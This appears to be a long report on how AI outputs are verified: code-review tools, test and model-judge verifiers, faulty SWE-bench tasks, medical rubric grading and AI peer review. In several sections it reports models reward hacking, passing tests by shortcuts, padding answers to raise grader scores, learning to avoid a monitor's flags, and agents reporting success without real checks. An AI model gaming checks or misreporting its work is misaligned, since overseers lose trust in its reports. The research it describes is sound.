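How often developers act on a comment is a better measure than how they feel about it, though it counts bad advice as a success if someone follows it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a figure from Google, where developers used machine-generated edits to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments. That system only fixed problems that reviewers had already found, which is easier than finding them.

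AI review hasn't solved the problem of having too much code to review. Developers at Microsoft who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues think this is because people with heavy workloads turn to the tools, rather than because the tools add work. But AI-generated code may take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

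In the Microsoft survey, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. This work stays with people, but a colleague who knows what the team wanted can do it without waiting to see how the change turns out. The obstacle for a model is that nobody has written down what the team wanted, and several interviewees blamed poor AI comments on knowledge that existed only in their colleagues' heads. The developers' remedies included documenting that knowledge and having authors review their own changes, with or without AI, before asking someone else to review them.

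### Three demands on a verifier

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, gives a fuller account of why intent is hard to check. It sets out three requirements for a verifier used in training. The verifier should be scalable, meaning practical to run on huge numbers of outputs; faithful, meaning its score reflects what the user wanted and not some narrow substitute; and robust against reward hacking. The Qwen team argues that most existing verifiers meet only two of these requirements.

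| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| Model judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The scheme is useful but oversimplified, because each "yes" is a matter of degree. Tests can become less reliable when models are trained against them, and a judge can be less faithful when it decides individual cases. In one of the team's experiments, model judges marked web pages against checklists averaging about 26 items. The judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, but when they compared individual pages from two models, they agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. If a tie counts as a third possible verdict, guessing would agree about a third of the time. A judge like this could help a company choose between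 models but would be poor at deciding whether a single page is good.

During training, when the judge read only the code and screenshots, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that plans clicks and other actions, carries them out in a real browser and scores the results. With this judge, code length stayed stable and the model scored higher on test tasks. Much of the gain in robustness came from giving the judge more information about how the page behaved.

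To make tests more faithful, the team built a model judge to inspect the coding tasks before training. The judge explores the code, runs commands and assesses whether the instruction is clear enough to follow and whether the tests check what it requires. The team compared five versions of the judge with human labels, using F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. The versions scored between 91 and 95 on unclear instructions and between 75 and 81 on mismatched tests, where the best result required showing the judge both worked examples and a correct solution.

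The second question is harder because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover and then notice what is missing. Even so, the filter was useful. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so much of their apparent difficulty came from bad instructions or tests. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two coding benchmarks and left a third about the same.

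Even with better tests, the model found shortcuts that passed without properly solving the problem. The team added a monitor that reads the full record of the model's work on each task and penalises suspicious behaviour. They kept updating the monitor as the model changed, which is close to retraining a verifier alongside the model it checks. The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source projects.

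| Share of all attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests by a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests cleanly | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row, the sum of the other two, shows why a test score alone can mislead. The model trained with the monitor scored almost eight points lower on the tests, although it solved many more problems properly. The monitor is a process check, and it corrected for tests that checked only the final code. But "clean" means only that the monitor flagged nothing, and the model had been trained to avoid being flagged. A shortcut that the monitor couldn't detect would count as clean. An independent reading of a sample of the clean solutions would show how much of the improvement is real.

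Model judges can also choose between attempts when there are no tests to run. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a model write a rubric for each coding task, using lessons from similar past tasks. They then had it score unfinished attempts and continue the most promising ones. With one coding model, a random pick from eight attempts passed the tests 58.6% of the time, and at least one of the eight passed 76.2% of the time. The best earlier judge reached 63.4%, and the new method reached 67.6%, about half of the possible gain over a random pick.

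In a separate training experiment, rubric scores agreed with the tests about which of two attempts was better in only 60% to 65% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Yet a model trained on those scores solved 51.6% of new tasks, slightly more than the 49.7% solved by a model trained on the test results. A stronger model had written the rubrics by studying which past attempts passed the tests, so the method still required somebody to write tests, although it did not need to run them during training.

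### When the tests are wrong

All of these results depend on the benchmark's tests, and many of those tests turned out to be faulty. Each SWE-bench task gives a model the code from before a change and a description of the problem. The original programmers wrote the grading tests to check their own solution, so a different solution that is just as good may fail them.

In 2024, OpenAI had people examine a sample of the original tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports that the annotators flagged 38.3% for unclear problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. This work produced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks meant to avoid these faults. Epoch AI, a research organisation, was confident that only 5% to 10% of the 500 were flawed, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted all the original changes.

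In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any faults in the other 362 tasks. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it recommended switching to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

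It has since withdrawn that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each of them several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Since neither group looked beyond the 286 flagged tasks, any broken tasks the filter missed would raise the figure.

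If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes could be incomplete fixes that weak tests didn't catch. In others, the model could have guessed or remembered details missing from the task description. The score therefore overstates how many problems the model solved properly, even though overly strict tests also reject some good work.

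The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The Qwen team's judge had a similar weakness with tests that don't match the instruction. In both cases, the checker has to notice something missing, which requires an idea of everything a complete solution should do. A model can help a great deal with such audits, but these results are a reason to keep engineers involved in finding what tests leave out.

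### What maintainers would accept

A project may not want a code change even if it passes sound tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes. Maintainers look after a project and decide what goes into it. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

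The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. To adjust for disagreement among reviewers, METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Averaged over the models, adjusted acceptance was 24 percentage points below the automated score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

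Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem, despite passing the tests. The maintainers gave these verdicts as soon as they had read the patches, so the disagreement between tests and experts has little to do with outcomes that take time to appear. Experts could label thousands of patches this way, and a model could learn from the labels. But the maintainers approved only 68% of the work that the projects had already accepted, which suggests that one maintainer's verdict is a noisy label. A verifier trained on a few maintainers might also learn their tastes along with their standards.

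METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. Newer models may also do better than those in the study, the most recent of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Who finds out later

A maintainer who accepts a change is partly predicting that the code will cause no trouble. Some of the questions behind that prediction can be answered much sooner than others.

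| Question about a change | When the answer arrives | Who usually finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Does it run and pass the tests? | Within minutes or hours | A program |
| Does it do what the team wanted? | On reading or first use | Reviewers and users |
| Can others build on it? | When somebody next has to change it | Later programmers |
| Does it suit the project? | Over several releases | Maintainers |
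| Does it leave a security hole? | Sometimes years later | Security researchers or attackers |

The Multi-step SWE benchmark can show the effects of a bad early decision within hours instead of years. It gives an AI agent a chain of 5 to 15 requests on the same codebase, and the agent has to build each on its own earlier code. One task, for example, takes a program through successive versions of the Lua programming language. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks were solved by none of them. Zeng and colleagues found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations.

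The low completion rate doesn't by itself show that the agents wrote code that was hard to extend. The tasks average about eight steps, and an agent with an independent 82% chance of passing each step would complete all eight about 20% of the time. The benchmark's tests also mostly check what the finished program does, not whether another programmer could understand it. The benchmark can still speed up feedback on whether code survives further changes, provided somebody knows which changes to ask for. Its designers knew because they took the changes from the later history of real software.

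Companies are accepting more AI-written code without waiting for all these answers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted changes per engineer within a year. Average monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

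| Measure of review | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The company's total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, so the lower percentage reviewed by people doesn't mean they were reviewing less. For every 100 earlier pull requests, about 39 got a written human comment. If the two sets of figures share roughly the same starting point, those 100 had grown to 310, of which about 65 got one. People were commenting on more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody else had read rose much faster, from about 11 to 99.

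The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that these measures miss unreported defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Most of the AI-written changes were only months old, so a problem that takes a year to surface would not show up in most of this data. The company had also adopted AI unusually eagerly and given its developers unlimited use of the tools, so other companies may see different results.

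Software has an advantage over most fields where feedback is slow, because its version histories record who changed each line and when. Researchers can use them to trace a later bug back to the change that introduced it. Over a few years, a company like this one could collect thousands of outcome labels and check whether changes approved by an AI reviewer later need fewer repairs than those approved by a person. The comparison would need care, because people probably spend their time on the riskier changes, but the company would at least learn whether its reviews had been useful.

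Developers who use AI the most currently often get the least human review of their code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, but less than 30% of those from developers who run fleets of AI agents. Part of this gap reflects how these developers already worked, since only about 50% of their pull requests got such a review in early 2024, before these tools were in use.

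Organisations disagree about whether this is a problem. Newman and colleagues note that the Debian project's guidelines require a person to review every change, while the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code at all. One developer they interviewed had built a review agent but was reluctant to let it run unattended, because he kept up with the product mainly by reading other people's changes. If nobody reads the changes, in a few years a company may have no one who understands the code well enough to repair it or to label examples for the next verifier.

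## Grading medical and professional work against rubrics

Medical advice, contracts and market reports have no test suite, so developers often grade them with a model that applies a rubric. For an answer about chest pain, the rubric divides "is this good advice?" into smaller questions, such as whether the answer includes advice to call an ambulance and whether it includes a question about when the pain began. A reader can answer most of these yes or no without knowing what later happened to the patient.

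### Writing the list

The points attached to each criterion matter as much as its wording. If a rubric gives 5 points for recommending urgent care and deducts 4 for an unsafe dose, an answer that does both scores 1, while an answer that does neither scores 0. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark of women's health questions, makes this less likely by deducting 5 points for failing a safety criterion and only 1 for a formatting fault. But as long as the points are added together, enough credit for other criteria can outweigh a dangerous error. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes, avoids this by using two separate checks and counting a run as successful only if it passes both. An AI agent handles 100 cases in an isolated medical records system, programs check what it did to the records, and a rubric covers its reasoning and notes.

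Experts seem to write better criteria than models do. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a test in which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%. But training can require thousands of rubrics, so models write many of them. As a compromise, *EnGRICH* used 12,000 comparisons with human critiques to teach a model what a good critique should cover, then applied what it learned to 48,000 comparisons that recorded only which answer was better. The resulting graders improved on seven general benchmarks, none of them specifically medical.

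A rubric can't cover every way a medical answer can fail. Physicians can list the facts an answer should include, but they can't foresee every false or misleading statement a model might make. They also write their criteria for a particular health system. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has a separate category for answers that miss local guidelines or rules on access to care. No criterion can cover whether the advice worked, because the grader has only the text.

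### Matching physicians

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations in 49 languages that OpenAI released in May 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI worked on it with 262 doctors from 60 countries. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, including which facts to include and whether to avoid jargon. There are 48,562 different criteria, almost ten per conversation. An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each one.

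OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with physicians using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". Like kappa, macro-F1 is low for a grader that always returns the more common verdict. Physicians marked 77% of HealthBench's criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

As a grader, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as physicians' agreement with one another. GPT-4.1 therefore meets the weakest standard for replacing an expert, which is to agree with experts about as often as they agree with each other.

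Borgohain and Mariathas then used 60,896 physician judgements to study why the physicians disagreed. Physicians judging the same answer on the same criterion gave different verdicts in 22.5% of cases. Little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or random. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test conversations would therefore reduce disagreement only a little, since missing information explained about 3% of its variation.

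Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't find a good way to tell in advance which cases would be contested. Given one contested and one uncontested case, their best predictor picked the contested one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This would make it hard for a developer to let the model grade the easy cases and send the contested ones to several physicians.

Newer benchmarks check their graders in similar ways. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compares its grader with two physicians on 50 cases. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians judge answers to 159 questions without seeing one another's verdicts or the grader's. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician to settle disagreements. Their grader would pass if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores,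 or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. This test is lenient because the quartile rule lets a grader pass while scoring below most of the physicians, and the interval rule is easier to satisfy with a small sample, which gives a wide interval.

OpenAI has also released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, with 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work. GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0. Doctors' answers scored 43.7, even though they had unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

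The result means the model's answers satisfied more of the rubric, which isn't quite the same as giving better advice. Doctors tend to write briefly; in *WHBench*, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500. A doctor who leaves out what a colleague already knows may lose points. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, which discourages padding but doesn't give a short answer credit for what it leaves out.

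### Comparing finished work across occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, covers a much wider range of work and uses comparisons instead of a list of verdicts. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. An average task would take an experienced professional seven hours. Experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by models. Each comparison took them more than an hour, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5 for the 220 tasks it made public.

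Each judge gives a score of 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the person's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on one comparison is

agreement = 1 − |expert's score − grader's score|

The grader's agreement with experts averaged 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Measured from that baseline, the grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement.

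These figures are averages from October 2025. The grader agreed less well with experts about the work of OpenAI's strongest models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Agreement was highest for weak models, both between the grader and experts and among the experts themselves, because weak models' work was easier to tell from a professional's. Grading therefore gets harder as models improve. OpenAI still recommends comparison by human experts and doesn't consider the grader a full substitute.

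The experts' preferences also reflected several qualities. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was especially strong on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. An expert comparing two sales forecasts can tell within an hour which is clearer and better argued, but not which will turn out to be correct.

### Training against a grader that agrees well

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described the general danger of training against a learned grader in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. When the researchers picked the best of many answers, the true gain roughly followed

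gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement and β reflects the imitation's flaws. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β. At twice that distance, it has disappeared.

A rubric might be harder to exploit than a single impression of quality because it sets explicit requirements. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, as the grader, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics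 but had no influence on the training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the grader had just started to credit and calculated what share of these credits, weighted by points, all three panel members rejected.

| Grader used in training | Agreement with panel before training | New medical credits rejected | New science credits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% medical, 75.8% science | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
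| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the model's training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. HealthBench, which was not used in training, confirmed the difference. With the weak grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, it rose until about step 350 and then held steady.

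An ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning that GPT-4o-mini was the worse grader to use in training. On a separate set of answers marked by medical experts, it reached a macro-F1 of 76.3 (out of 100), and GPT-OSS-120B reached 80.2. A developer who saw only those scores might reasonably have chosen the cheaper grader. Plesner and colleagues found that a grader's agreement with stronger models didn't reliably predict how well it would work in training. Here the grader that agreed more with the experts did work better in training, but two graders are too few to establish a rule.

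The expert marks also make the strong grader's error rate less certain. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on the same medical test, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, and their unanimous rejections matched the experts' "fail" labels with a macro-F1 of about 80. So when the panel rejects a credit that the strong grader gave, the panel may be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds because a credit counts as an error only if all three models reject it, but that rule doesn't remove mistakes the three models share. The experts had also marked answers from older GPT-4 models, not from a model trained to score well with a grader. The researchers ran each training set-up only once.

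The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to say that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and to suggest paracetamol instead. In 36% of the false credits, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of such a requirement, for example by suggesting paracetamol without mentioning blood pressure. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied. In 29%, it accepted a related point, such as a general remark about the side effects of painkillers. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate items might prevent many of these errors.

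Because a panel of leading models is expensive to run, the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the trained model. They gave it the rubric, had it write ten answers to each question, and calculated how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric requires without being shown it. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of where the panel's score peaked. A developer could stop training there without consulting the panel.

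In this test, the panel also gave the model a score of 0.75 on medical questions before any training, when the model could read the rubric. No trained version came close without the rubric. Much of what the model lacked was apparently an idea of what the rubric's author wanted, rather than medical knowledge.

### High scores for worse answers

A more accurate grader can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows how the ratings without a rubric changed on a seven-point scale.

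| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The way the rubrics distributed points is a likely explanation. About 90% of the points rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer than before of the criteria for being correct or leaving something out. Its answers became 2.8 times as long and made more false claims, much like the padded explanations that Arunkumar and colleagues got from a check that didn't penalize irrelevant features. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are better balanced, but 76% of their points still reward including content.

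These ratings have their own bias. When judging without a rubric, the panel was instructed to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which is sensible but favours the untrained model's style. No physician made these comparisons. The result is good evidence that the rubric and a general judgement of quality disagreed, but weaker evidence of how much worse a doctor would think the answers had become.

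A model's average score can rise even as it gets much worse on some questions. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a health model that lost most of its HealthBench points through omissions. Its developers trained it to include more of the required content, which raised its score on HealthBench Professional from 0.503 to 0.601. But on the questions where the model got worse, its score fell by 0.252, and by 0.508 on such questions in a harder version of HealthBench. The developers discarded that round of training. After they removed boilerplate from the training examples and shortened the training, the model reached 0.634.

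### Experts and lay reviewers as fault-finders

Experts could look for the faults that a rubric misses, provided they find more than a model does. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FindTheFlaws*, using long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban (an artificial language), plus a small set in law. Experts first marked the errors. Models and, in most fields, other experts then had to say what was wrong with each flawed solution or sentence. The table shows how often they identified the right error.

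| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Law | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Arguments about whether code works | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Arguments about code with the right verdict but faulty reasons | 40.1% | 26.4% |

Experts clearly outperformed most models only in Lojban, plausibly because models have seen little Lojban text. OpenAI's o3 was the only model to match the experts there. The surgery figures are too close to show a difference. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may have closed the remaining gaps.

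The human figures also depend on how many clinicians took part. One clinician provided the result for the medical exam questions, while the surgery result is a majority vote of three. The questions also differ, so voting may not explain the whole difference between the results, but beating one clinician is a lower standard than beating several. Recchia and colleagues note that a group of clinicians might have done better on the exam questions.

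Both models and people did worst when an argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Similarly, a medical answer can recommend the right drug because of a mistaken diagnosis, and a rubric that only checks for the drug's name would give it full credit.

People also make a kind of error that more time doesn't necessarily fix. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) paid 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, each with two possible answers. The freelancers gave their own view, read GPT-4's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching online, then gave a final view. They knew that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right.

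GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, the freelancers were right on 74%, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose during the research even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and took that as support for its answer. Half of the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but they did no better than the other half. Experts judged that when GPT-4's answer was wrong, only 39% of its research questions would have led a layperson in a useful direction.

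The same study reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy raises the team's score without anyone catching the model's mistakes, and it stops helping once the model can answer every question the person can.

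The study didn't test experts checking work in their own field, and physicians may be harder to mislead about medicine than freelancers are about surgery. Still, the results are a reason to collect an expert's verdict before showing them the grader's, as the clinical benchmark with three senior physicians did. An expert who sees the grader's verdict first may agree too readily. The grader would then look more accurate than it is, and a later grader trained on those labels would learn the first grader's mistakes.

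### From physicians' approval to patients' health

None of these medical scores measures what happened to a patient. HealthBench could not, because its conversations are simulated. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some were generated synthetically and others came from people testing models for weaknesses. PhysicianBench goes further by checking what an agent did to a patient's record, but it does not check whether the patient recovered.

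An answer can satisfy every criterion in a rubric and still fail to help the patient. The patient may not follow it, the symptoms may have an unusual cause, or the standard treatment may not work for that person. Physicians' approval is only a proxy for health, as a drug's effect on a blood test is for its effect on survival. Agreement between a grader and physicians can't show how well approval predicts health, because neither judgment is based on what happened to the patient.

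Measuring the effect on patients requires following them, and detecting a small improvement requires many patients. Suppose a model with a higher rubric score reduces the share of patients with complications from 10% to 9%. A trial comparing it with the older model would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It would need more if it assigned whole clinics to one model or the other. Developers can rerun HealthBench on every new version of a model, but they could put very few versions through a trial of that size, and each might be out of date before the results arrived.

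## Judging scientific papers and research ideas

Reviewers of a scientific paper judge whether its method is sound, whether the work is new, whether the finding will replicate and whether it matters. A careful reader with the data can check the method and statistics within days, and a literature search can settle much of whether the work is new. Somebody has to repeat the study with new data to learn whether the finding replicates, and that may not happen for years. The finding's importance depends on what other researchers later do with it.

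### Two committees, one paper

Developers often test an AI reviewer by how well it agrees with human reviewers, but those reviewers often disagree with each other. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has measured this disagreement twice. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* describes the 2014 experiment, in which the organisers sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a 2021 repeat with 882 papers, in which the committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper.

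The two committees reached different decisions on 23% of the papers. If each had accepted as many papers at random, they would have differed on 35%, so their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.34. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, much as in 2014. They agreed least about which papers were best. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists.

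An AI reviewer could therefore match human committees and still reject half of the papers any one committee accepts. Low agreement wouldn't prove the AI was bad either, since a perfect judge of quality would also often disagree with the committees. Some of the disagreement is about borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting certain borderline cases as disagreements, the disagreement rate fell to 16%. But even co-authors, who know the work well, disagreed about which of their joint papers was better roughly a third of the time when asked to rank them.

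### An AI review for every submission

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence ran the first full-scale trial of AI reviewing for its 2026 meeting. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. Earlier trials were more limited. One helped NeurIPS authors with a checklist in 2024, and another gave feedback to human reviewers at the ICLR conference in 2025.

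The AAAI system examined each paper in five passes, one each for story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check the evaluations and mathematics, and search the web to assess significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews included no scores or recommendations, so the trial can't show how often the system would have agreed with the committees' decisions.

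Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses to a survey of authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee reviewers. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Among reviewers and the senior researchers, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews came from the AI, so these ratings may not represent everyone's view.

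The researchers also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had inserted into papers from the previous year's conference. Another model judged whether each review identified the error. The table compares the full system with a model given a single instruction to review the paper.

| Type of planted error | Found with a single instruction | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
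| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

These rates don't count false alarms, so a review that complained about everything would score well. Without human reviewers' results on the same papers, it is also hard to say whether 64% is good.

The system was weakest on significance. In written comments about the trial, survey respondents complained most often that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Part of the problem was deciding what to emphasise. The pass devoted to significance found 53% of the planted significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

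### Repeating the analysis and searching for earlier work

A more demanding check is to repeat a paper's analysis on its original data. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had language models analyse the data behind 180 published studies and compared the results with the original findings. They conclude that models can support systematic audits but can't replace expert judgement.

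The data needed to reproduce a paper's results often isn't available. SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, studied the credibility of social and behavioural science with 865 researchers. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data was available for only 24% of 600 papers. Researchers tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers and succeeded, at least approximately, for 74%. The rate was 91% when the original authors had shared both data and code. Requiring authors to share both might therefore improve this kind of checking more than a better model would.

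When SCORE researchers combined their measures, they found only weak relationships between different signs of credibility, including whether a result could be reproduced from the same data and whether it replicated in new data. So in social science, a process score may correlate only weakly with the outcome.

Novelty is easier to check in principle, because the earlier work already exists. Yet *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that only 38% of 24 automated research systems had a reported method for checking novelty, while 83% had released code. A search can prove that an idea is old by finding it in an earlier paper, but finding no match doesn't prove that the idea is new. Someone also has to decide whether a small difference from earlier work is worth publishing.

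### What the original authors saw

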